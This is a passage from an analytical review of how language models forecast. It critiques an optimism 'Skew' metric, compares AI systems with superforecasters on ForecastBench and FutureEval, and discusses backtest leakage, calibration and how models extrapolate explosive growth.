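| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 |
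| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 |

Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training sets the direction of the bias, and that different developers' methods push it in opposite directions. They suggest that Llama's training put more weight on helpfulness and Qwen's more on truthfulness, but they present this as a hypothesis to test.

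Some of the base scores come from incomplete data, because base models often don't produce an answer in the requested format. Only 58–63% of the answers from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B were readable. For Mistral-Small-24B the figure was 11%, which makes its result nearly useless. Whether a question was about success or failure reportedly didn't affect how often Llama's answers were unreadable, but the missing answers could still have contained different numbers from the readable ones. The Llama pattern is more reliable, since the two smallest Llama models gave readable answers at least 91% of the time and had the largest increases.

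### Why Skew isn't optimism

A more serious problem is the score itself. Removing the brackets from the formula gives

$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{success}) + P(\text{failure}) - 100.$$

A model could swap its probabilities for success and failure without changing their sum, and therefore keep the same Skew. A measure of optimism should change with that swap, so Skew does not measure optimism.

| P(success) | P(failure) | Skew |
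|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 60 | 55 | +15 |
| 55 | 60 | +15 |
| 70 | 15 | −15 |

Suppose a type of business succeeds half the time. A model that gives it a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure is far too optimistic, but its Skew is zero. A model that answers 60% and 55% is inconsistent more than optimistic, yet scores +15. The last row is Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, which their formula counts as pessimistic.

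Skew also fails to detect the kind of optimism that web text seems most likely to teach. In the earlier product example, the model that imitates optimistic articles gives 70% for "on time" and 30% for "late", so its Skew is zero. The merely agreeable model gives 60% for each, so its Skew is +20.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) use the same arithmetic in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*. They asked 19 models what number each of several probability words stands for. They then added the numbers for opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely", subtracted 100, and called the result a "complementarity gap" rather than optimism. They point out that the gap can't show which word of the pair is off, or in which direction.

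Cho and Koshiyama partly address the problem by reporting the two probabilities separately for six models. The last column of the table below, which is not from their paper, averages a model's probability of success with one minus its probability of failure. If a model adds the same amount to both probabilities, the additions cancel out.

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Combined chance of success |
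|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47% |

Cho and Koshiyama define classical optimism as a probability of success above 50 and a probability of failure below 50. None of the six models fits that definition. Gemini Pro 3.1 and, narrowly, Claude Haiku 4.5 fit their definition of pessimism, yet both count among the 14 optimists. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from "joint inflation" of both answers rather than a preference for success, but they still list it as optimistic in their headline result.

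The combined chances of success are all between 46% and 51%. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a supposedly pessimistic model, is about the same as for Claude Haiku 4.5 and slightly higher than for Gemini Pro 3.1. Even the combined figure can't show whether a model is biased, because nobody knows how often people in invented scenarios succeed. For example, if most students like the one in the exam scenario pass, a forecast of 50% is too low.

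The robustness checks don't resolve the problem with the measure. In one, Cho and Koshiyama varied whether the scenario was about a stranger, the user or the user's friend, and the results changed by less than two points. This makes flattery an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a tendency to give a high probability to whatever event the question names, which would affect all three versions equally.

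In another check, they warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, and they conclude that the warning removed only about a third of its Skew of +10. However, Skew adds two estimates together, so if both fell by 3.5 points, Skew would fall by 7, from +10 to +3.

A model could also follow the warning without changing its Skew. It would lower the probability it gives to success and raise the probability it gives to failure. If these moved from 70% and 40% to 60% and 50%, the correction would be large, but Skew would stay at +10. The test therefore can't show whether a warning reduces optimism.

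The same flaw affects a smaller pilot, in which seven models rated the significance of opportunities and risks from 0 to 100. A model that rated both at 70 would have a skew of +40, so the reported skews of +16 to +42 do not establish Cho and Koshiyama's conclusion that the models considered opportunities more significant.

### What could push the sum above 100%

Skew does detect that many models give complementary events probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Random error alone probably wouldn't cause this. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), which explains many human biases as the effect of noise, reports that people's estimates for two complementary events add up to 100% on average. A more plausible cause is that models give similar answers to every question. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that giving the same answer to every question also breaks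 the rules of probability. A model that always answered 60% would have a Skew of +20.

The excess also appears where no outcome is good or bad. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues added up a post-trained model's confidence in each of the four possible answers to an exam question. When the prompt presented the answers as the model's own, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how they asked. When it presented them as the user's, the average was between 135% and 243%. If the model were simply agreeing with the user, the totals would be higher for the user's answers.

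Other models err in the opposite direction. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models separately whether each of three mutually exclusive labels applied to an item. One model's probabilities added up to 114% on average and another's to 71%. Models can therefore differ in the sign of their Skew without differing in optimism.

A tendency to answer "yes" could explain some positive Skew scores, but not all models have it, so it needs to be checked for each model. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), twelve older models leaned modestly towards "yes", with an average forecast of 57% on 31 real questions, of which 45% resolved Yes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two options and then as yes/no questions. In English, the yes/no wording increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between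 31% and 203%. Most models leaned towards "no" even when "no" meant agreeing.

Asking the two questions separately also makes contradictions more likely. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of related future events. In separate chats, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4.

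Newer models may have less of this problem. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that they almost always passed simple checks on whether their probabilities add up. But the models could work out exact answers to those questions from records in the prompt, which made them easier to answer consistently than a question about an invented student.

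A better test of optimism would keep the event the same and change who benefits from it. Given the same weather report, a model's forecast of rain shouldn't depend on whether the scenario is about a farmer who needs rain or a couple planning an outdoor wedding. An optimistic model would forecast a higher chance of rain in the farmer's scenario. An agreeable model would inflate both forecasts by about the same amount, so their difference would still be close to zero.

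### Models in the role of finance executives

A prompt can also ask a model to answer as someone optimistic. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer as the chief financial officers of particular companies in a long-running survey, where these executives rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. For each of 6,075 real answers from 2002 to 2025, they gave the model the survey date, a company profile and, where possible, up to 12 of the executive's earlier answers. They also let it search the web but told it to ignore anything from after the survey date.

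The model's average rating was 56.6, below the executives' average of 60.1. The model therefore didn't exaggerate the executives' optimism when playing their role, although OptimismBench classes GPT-5.4 as an optimist.

The executives' earlier answers probably kept the model's ratings realistic. When the model was given only an executive's earlier answers, its ratings explained 31% of the variation in the real answers. They explained about 10% when it had the company profile and web search but no earlier answers, and 38% when it had everything. The average of 56.6 is therefore weak evidence of how optimistic the model would make an executive sound if it relied only on its training text.

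When the model had no earlier answers from executives, it also predicted much the same rating for all of them. Within a typical quarter, its ratings for first-time respondents were only 26% as spread out as the real ones, compared with 90% for executives whose earlier answers it had seen. A poll of a hundred simulated executives without earlier answers would show far more agreement than a poll of real executives, and someone could mistake that agreement for strong evidence about the economy.

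The survey measures mood, and the study compared the model with the executives rather than with later economic outcomes, so it can't show whether the model or the executives were too optimistic. It does suggest caution about forecasts a model makes in an assigned role, because the model's rating depended heavily on whose history the prompt contained.

### What the pairs show about pretraining

The base models gave fairly well-calibrated probabilities to exam answers, and their calibration became much worse after post-training. This is evidence against web text as the main source of overconfidence in those probabilities. However, the base models were already bad at stating percentages. Since forecasters usually state percentages, pretraining remains a plausible contributor to overconfident forecasts.

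The pairs don't show where the optimism comes from. The eleven base models in OptimismBench had an average Skew of −1.5, and five of them scored below zero. These scores aren't evidence against a general optimism learned from web text, because Skew doesn't measure optimism. A base model that had absorbed the optimism of company announcements could still score zero. Cho and Koshiyama released the models' responses, so other researchers could calculate the combined chance of success for each base model and see whether post-training changed it.

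Post-training alone may not explain why the Qwen and Llama families shifted in opposite directions. The families also differ in their pretraining, and the same post-training might affect them differently. Itzhak and colleagues found signs of this when they swapped instruction data between OLMo-7B and T5-11B. On a test of whether models favour certain outcomes over risky ones, scored from −1 to 1, post-training moved the OLMo base model from 0.00 to −0.13 and the T5 base model from 0.09 to 0.17. After the swap, most of the OLMo models still scored below zero and most of the T5 models still scored above it.

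The swap suggests that pretraining had already made OLMo likely to develop a bias in the direction seen after instruction tuning, even though the base model showed none. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the instruction data look like the only cause. An unbiased base model is therefore weaker evidence against the web-text explanation than it first appears.

To try the same swap with forecasts, researchers could use OLMo as one of the base models, because its training and instruction data are both public.

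## Results from forecasting benchmarks and tournaments

Two large tests, ForecastBench and FutureEval, measure how well AI systems forecast by using questions about real events whose outcomes aren't yet known. Exam questions and invented scenarios can't measure this. In the latest results from both tests, the best AI systems were about as accurate as leading human forecasters, so learning from web text doesn't prevent a system from forecasting well. But the tests supply precise questions and let systems read current news, so they don't measure what a model would predict in an article it wrote.

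### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which has 500 yes/no questions in each round. Scores on yes/no questions don't capture some errors about how large a change will be. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from templates and public data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions", which come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative and often concern one-off events.

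Forecasters answer different sets of questions, and some sets are harder than others, so ForecastBench adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, explains the method for market questions. ForecastBench takes the forecaster's squared error on each question and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due. If $d$ is the average of these differences and $C$ is the market's own average Brier score, the published score is

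$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{C + d}\right).$$

Higher is better. Perfect forecasts score 100, and answering 50% to everything scores 50.

The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one round of questions in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. The superforecasters' Brier score on these was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so $d$ was −0.017. With $C$ at 0.077, their Brier Index was 75.6.

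### The claim of parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The highest-ranked system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them.

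When FRI tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the p-value was 0.41. If they were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these results proves equality, because a test with too little data can also miss a real difference. FRI says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

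Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named AI system had done before. It scored 76.6 to their 75.6 in Dominus's August figures. Its $d$ was −0.022, well inside the 95% interval for the superforecasters' own score (−0.035 to −0.002), so the lead could easily be due to chance.

Luck is a particular concern because developers have entered hundreds of systems. If many systems were equally good, the top scorer would usually look better than it was. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* mentions "multiple AI attempts" among features that may favour AI.

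### Is the human baseline fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the parity claim in July. Its *Not So Fast* objects that FRI compared a single set of human forecasts from 2024 with AI systems that kept improving. The superforecasters had worked mostly alone and rarely revised their answers, although earlier research had found that teams forecast better than individuals.

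An earlier article, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in little time. About eight of them answered each question, while a small commercial project would use at least 16. Developers now also know where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters couldn't do in 2024.

Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend human forecasters, but FRI agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The difficulty adjustment is the main reply to the objection. According to Dominus, when FRI tested it on simulated forecasters, the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had received an unusually easy or hard mix of market questions and found that correcting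 for this would change $d$ by only 0.0006.

These checks can't show how well superforecasters would do today, now that people also have AI assistants. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses by Metaculus, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24–28%. But market prices may also have become more accurate since 2024. If so, beating them by the same margin would now take more skill, and the comparison would understate the AI systems.

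FRI planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. As of early December, it appears to have published no results from them.

### Do the systems copy market prices?

On market questions, ForecastBench's prompts include the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment quotes FRI's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices. On 26 of 122 questions, GPT-4.5 submitted the price as its forecast. A model can therefore score well on market questions by staying close to the given price, without using any judgment of its own.

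Dominus calculated what copying is worth.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the newer price from the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own test models relied almost entirely on the market price, and they would have scored better by copying it exactly. But they had no access to news, so the table doesn't show that a system with a search engine would do as badly without prices.

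Cassi scored more than four points above what it would have scored by copying even the newer market price, so copying can't explain its score. The superforecasters also had the prices, and one wrote that a market price of 36% was "about right". Comparing them with Cassi is therefore fairer than the complaint about copying implies.

It is less clear whether Cassi or the superforecasters beat the market. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the due date, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. Without the correction, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were significantly more accurate. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the reference group from the start,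 but weaker for Cassi, which FRI singled out because it had ranked highly on largely the same questions.

Good Judgment also describes a test by the *Financial Times* on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market, and wrote in one explanation that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment says that superforecasters did better, for example by staying at 100% before a rate cut in September 2025 while the market was in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve schedules only eight decisions a year, so the sample is small, and an overconfident forecaster would also have scored well on that cut.

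The people who set these prices lose real money on Polymarket when they are wrong, and lose play money or get a worse score on the other three sites. A system that starts from a market price can therefore avoid the influence of unscored commentary, even if that commentary has made the underlying model worse at forecasting.

### Professionals against bots in FutureEval

Metaculus runs FutureEval, which doesn't depend on old human forecasts. Its *FutureEval spring results* describes the season from January to April 2026, in which 173 forecasting bots competed on 297 scored questions. Some questions had numeric or multiple-choice answers instead of yes or no. A new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes.

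Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their track records, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which addresses two of Good Judgment's objections to ForecastBench. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, but they could look up any betting market on the same event.

Metaculus compares the professionals with a team of ten bots. It picks the bots that did best on the other questions, so luck on the shared ones can't get a bot onto the team. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happens, the bot team's score is

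$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}\right).$$

If the professionals gave an event 80%, the bots gave it 72%, and it happened, the bots would score −10.5. The next table shows each season's average score converted to a typical ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability as a share of the professionals' |
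|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 99.7% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points a question, with a p-value of 0.935. This means that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much in 93.5% of such seasons. The interval in the last row, calculated from the p-value, is consistent with either team being modestly better. The improvement since spring could also be chance (p = 0.784), but most of the large gap from 2025 has gone.

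Individual professionals still did better than most individual bots. In a combined ranking, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so parity holds only for a small, carefully chosen group of bots.

In spring, the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the shared questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions (+3.47) and worse on yes/no questions (−2.51). Both groups of questions are small, so the difference may not hold in a larger sample.

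Other, less controlled competitions show similar results. In August 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville thought that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he has changed his view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots. De Neufville now works with Preseen, which makes one of the competing systems, but he warns that cup results are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons.

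In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top human performance on traditional questions. There is good evidence that they equal it, but still little evidence that they beat it. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) repeats a founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Such stories add little evidence, because people whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it.

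### How later information leaks into backtests

Researchers had claimed parity before, mostly based on backtests. In a backtest, they ask a system about events that have already happened and try to withhold all later information. This is quick but easy to do badly. A model's training text may run past its official cutoff, and a search engine may misdate an article or return an old page that someone has since updated.

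Telling a model to ignore what it knows about an outcome doesn't fully remove the effect of that knowledge on its forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know the outcomes.

Even a small leak can change which of two closely matched forecasters scores better. The review describes AIA Forecaster, which had a Brier score of 0.108 in a backtest on two ForecastBench rounds, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. Its developers estimated that leaks affected 1.65% of its search results. A forecaster with a true score of 0.111 would score 0.108 if leaked articles gave away the answers to 3% of the questions. Since a forecast may draw on many search results, a leak rate of 1.65% could affect more than 3% of questions. The developers also tested the system on 64 live markets, which they say were too few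 to show whether it was more or less accurate than the market consensus.

Another system appeared to beat the human crowd on 177 past Metaculus questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against the crowd's 0.0952. Its score was 0.0999 before a statistical correction that the crowd's forecasts didn't receive, and another researcher found that the result didn't hold on different questions.

ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid the problem by collecting forecasts before the outcome exists. Timing still differs slightly in FutureEval because the bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of the professionals' three-day window. A professional who answered early and didn't return would have had older news than the bots.

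### Calibration

A tournament score combines calibration with discrimination, so a system could match the superforecasters and still be overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, from 2025, measured calibration separately with a new benchmark, KalshiBench. The benchmark has 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved in October and November 2025. Five models received each question and its rules, but no news. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, and the paper concludes that every model was overconfident.

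The figure for GPT-5.2 is probably far too high. The prompt asked for a yes or no answer, followed by the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a confidence above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions, although only 40% of them resolved Yes. If it had answered "yes" each time, about 40% of its answers would have been right, but 65% were. GPT-5.2 probably often answered "no" and then gave its confidence in that "no", which the scoring treated as the probability of "yes". DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 seem to have done the same on some questions.

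If all of GPT-5.2's numbers were its confidence in its own answers, it was 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time, so it was still overconfident by about 15 percentage points. The paper's averages would then imply a Brier score of about 0.25 instead of the reported 0.433. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.24.

Claude's figures are more trustworthy and show overconfidence at both extremes. Its 36 lowest forecasts averaged 5%, but 19% of those events happened. Its 20 highest averaged 95%, but only 70% of those events happened. Both groups are small, and Claude had no access to news that might have helped it anticipate surprises.

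The paper also concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, but it compared different models. Metaculus ran eight models in a standard and a higher-reasoning version, and the higher-reasoning version scored better every time, including for GPT-5.2. FutureEval uses logarithmic scores, which penalize confident mistakes heavily, so a large increase in overconfidence would probably have shown in the scores.

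Lu's 2025 study of 464 Metaculus questions is mainly evidence about accuracy, because its Brier scores don't separate miscalibration from other sources of error. Sarfati and colleagues measured calibration in their 2026 experiments, but they used different questions from KalshiBench's, so their results can't show whether calibration has improved.

Many bot makers correct a model's calibration after it has answered. One method, logistic recalibration, uses resolved questions to fit a curve that converts the model's stated probabilities into more accurate ones. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes/no questions from the first half of 2025. Others limit how extreme a forecast can be. In a survey after the autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of prize winners said they did this, and they tended to score higher than the other winners.

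Under the logarithmic score, raising a forecast from 97% to 99.9% gains about 3 points if the event happens and loses 340 if it doesn't. It takes roughly 115 successes to make up for one failure, which is why a bot's maker might limit how extreme its forecasts can be. Such a limit may make the bot well calibrated even if the model it uses is still overconfident.

### Leaning towards "no" or towards 50%

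In Metaculus's spring season, 67% of the yes/no questions resolved No, so a model that leaned towards "no" would have had an advantage. Answering 33% to every question would have earned a Brier score of 0.22, compared with 0.25 for answering 50%. Metaculus encourages this lean in its own bots by telling them, in the standard prompt, that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome".

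If a model were biased towards "no", its average forecast would be lower than the share of questions that resolved Yes. On KalshiBench, Claude's forecasts averaged about 44%, while 40% of the events happened. This slight lean towards "yes" could be chance. Studies of older models found leanings in both directions, so models don't seem to all err in the same direction.

A model that hedges numerically would put many of its forecasts near 50%. Claude shows little sign of this, since 70 of its 300 forecasts were between 40% and 60%, only slightly more than the 60 expected if it had spread them evenly. The score of 51.5 for ForecastBench's test models without prices isn't evidence of hedging either, because a model can get the same score by making bold forecasts that are often wrong.

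Hedging would hurt a forecaster's score on ForecastBench. Dominus found that half of the benchmark's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Forecasting 10% for an event with a true chance of 2% adds 0.0064 to the expected Brier score, which is more than the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters on market questions. The leading systems must therefore be giving extreme probabilities when the evidence supports them.

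### How much do prompts matter?

Asking a model for a story instead of a forecast can make its predictions much less accurate, as Lu found when o3 wrote a scripted conversation. Rewording a direct request usually matters less. Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock and Mellers (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 38 prompts on four models and found that most made a negligible difference. Mentioning base rates helped slightly, while telling models to use Bayesian reasoning made them clearly less accurate.

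Metaculus saw a similar pattern in its own experiments. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did badly in two rounds of tests, and no prompt made a weaker model forecast as well as a leading one. In one experiment, Metaculus searched for a prompt that brought GPT-4.1's forecasts closer to the average Metaculus user's. The prompt it found did well on that measure, but in a live tournament it scored 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original prompt.

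Prompts may still help in some cases. In the spring 2026 season, GPT-4.1 with an optimised prompt came seventh among 65 bots that Metaculus ran itself, just ahead of the standard version of the newer GPT-5.2, though the margin could easily be due to chance.

The prompts in these experiments differed in how they requested a number, but all of them requested one. The experiments therefore don't test whether requesting a number moves a model away from the style of opinion columns, as the argument about bettors and forecasting sites suggested it might.

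### The help that tournament systems receive

Tournament systems get help with nearly everything that makes unscored predictions unreliable. The organisers choose the event, the deadline and the test for whether the event happened. Metaculus's standard prompt makes the model consider the time remaining, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about. Its bots then average five forecasts. Some outside teams use models they have trained themselves, so their results don't depend only on what an ordinary assistant learned.

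Current information is especially important. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that AIA Forecaster's Brier score was 3.6 times as high without search in a live test. The poor results of models without news or prices therefore can't be blamed on punditry in their training data, because these models may not know what has happened since their training cutoff.

Good Judgment reports that in its trials, leading models struggled to write clear, resolvable questions on complex topics. They assumed that data existed when it didn't, and they left room for disagreement about the outcome. However, Good Judgment gives no figures and sells question-writing services, and Chandak and colleagues used models to generate usable questions automatically from dated news articles. If models do commonly struggle to write clear questions, a model could forecast well on other people's questions and still make vague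 predictions in its own prose.

Commentators also often make conditional claims, for example about what a ceasefire will lead to if talks fail. Alexander writes that FRI tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. FRI is preparing a new test.

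## Forecasts of fast growth

Yes/no questions can miss large errors about amounts. A model might correctly predict that an outbreak will pass 100 cases and still be wrong by thousands about the total. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026) reported that more capable language models made worse forecasts than less capable ones when a quantity grew ever faster and might then suddenly fall. The forecasts were more often too low than too high, although web text could plausibly teach models to expect booms to continue.

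### Scoring a forecast of an amount

Merrill and colleagues asked models for five percentiles instead of a single number. A model's 90th percentile is the amount that it thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below. To score these forecasts they used the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the amount will be $z$ or less, and $y$ is the actual amount, then

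$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \left(F(z) - \mathbb{1}[z \ge y]\right)^2 dz.$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[z \ge y]$ is 1 if $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. At each threshold $z$, the squared difference is the Brier score for the question "Will the amount be $z$ or less?" The integral adds up these scores over all thresholds. Lower scores are better, and the score is in the same units as the forecast.

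Suppose an outbreak reaches 200 cases. A cautious forecaster had given 50 and 250 cases equal chances, and a bold one had given 50 cases a 10% chance and 2,000 cases a 90% chance.

| Forecaster | Chance of more than 100 cases | Brier score on that question | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 0.25 | 50 |
| Bold | 90% | 0.01 | about 1,460 |

The bold forecaster does much better on the yes/no question but much worse over the whole range. Nearly all of the bold forecaster's CRPS comes from the thresholds between 200 and 2,000, which contribute $0.9^2 \times 1{,}800 = 1{,}458$. If the higher figure had been 20,000 instead of 2,000, the Brier score would still be 0.01, but the CRPS would be about 16,000.

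### Game worlds and synthetic epidemics

The first test used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Computer players played each game for 60 turns. The language models then read a report on the game so far and forecast amounts such as a civilisation's treasury or territory up to 210 turns later. The games were new, so their outcomes couldn't be in any model's training text. Models rarely misread the reports. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026), which studied the same kind of game, found that nine models made almost no errors on questions about the current turn.

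Merrill and colleagues ranked the models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on an index that combines many capability benchmarks. They calculated the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, which would be 1 if more capable models always forecast better and −1 if they always forecast worse. The correlation was +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from −0.72 to −0.02, barely excluding zero.

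On yes/no questions about the same worlds, more capable models did better (+0.45). They also did better when the researchers converted their percentile forecasts into yes/no answers.

The long-range reversal appeared for treasury, territory, population and number of cities, all of which can fall. It didn't appear for the number of technologies, which can't fall, or for overall score, which can fall but is designed to avoid long declines. Much of the effect came from the treasury, which dropped by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of worlds. The correlation for the other three quantities was −0.26, which could be due to chance.

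To find out what caused the reversal, the researchers generated 50 artificial epidemics. In their model, the number of new infections each day is

$$\frac{\beta S I}{N},$$

where $S$ people can still catch the disease, $I$ are infected, $N$ is the population and $\beta$ is the transmission rate. Cases grow almost exponentially while nearly everyone can still catch the disease. Later, a public-health measure cuts $\beta$ by 30–70%. The models saw 60 days of case numbers, without being told what the numbers were, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. A control set had steady, linear growth followed by a similar sudden drop.

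The correlation was −0.62 for the epidemics and +0.61 for the linear series. It was also positive (+0.70) when the drop in the linear series was permanent. A crash alone therefore doesn't make capable models worse. The exponential growth before the crash matters because extrapolating it can produce enormous errors. With settings in the middle of the study's range, infections initially grow by about 26% a day, and 210 more days at that rate would multiply them by about $10^{21}$.

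Every artificial epidemic eventually declined. The researchers didn't test fast growth that continued, where extrapolating should have helped.

### Measles, house prices and hyperinflation

The researchers repeated the test on historical data, again without labels.

| Data | Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices, 36 months after December 2005 | 19 cities | −0.67 |
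| Consumer prices in hyperinflations | 12 episodes | −0.59 |
| US measles, 20 weeks ahead | 1,339 state-seasons | −0.41 |
| US influenza, recent seasons | 50 regional seasons | +0.14 (could be chance) |

Merrill and colleagues chose the first three sets because they knew the trend had broken. This selection can make a sensible forecaster look bad. Suppose 30% of booms continue to 10,000 and 70% fall back to 100. A forecaster who states those probabilities has an average CRPS of 2,079, compared with 2,970 for one who always predicts a crash. But if the test includes only booms that crashed, the first forecaster scores 891 and the second gets a perfect 0.

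Measles is a fairer test because the researchers used every season from 1928 to 1962 that had enough data and at least a modest outbreak. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse from about 12 weeks ahead. The researchers still used data from the whole season to choose a starting point before the peak.

The influenza result suggests that the reversal isn't a general feature of disease data. The researchers think influenza showed no reversal because it doesn't grow explosively enough. Even the most explosive historical epidemics had a median overshoot of only three times. A test on those older epidemics also found no reversal, but it included only seven models.

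### Usually too low, occasionally far too high

The forecasts were usually too low, even though these results seem to show capable models overestimating growth. About 90% of outcomes should be below a forecaster's 90th percentile. On average across models, only 61% were in the longest game forecasts for the four quantities that could decrease, and only 21% were for measles 16 weeks ahead. More capable models gave higher 90th percentiles, which brought the share of outcomes below them closer to 90%.

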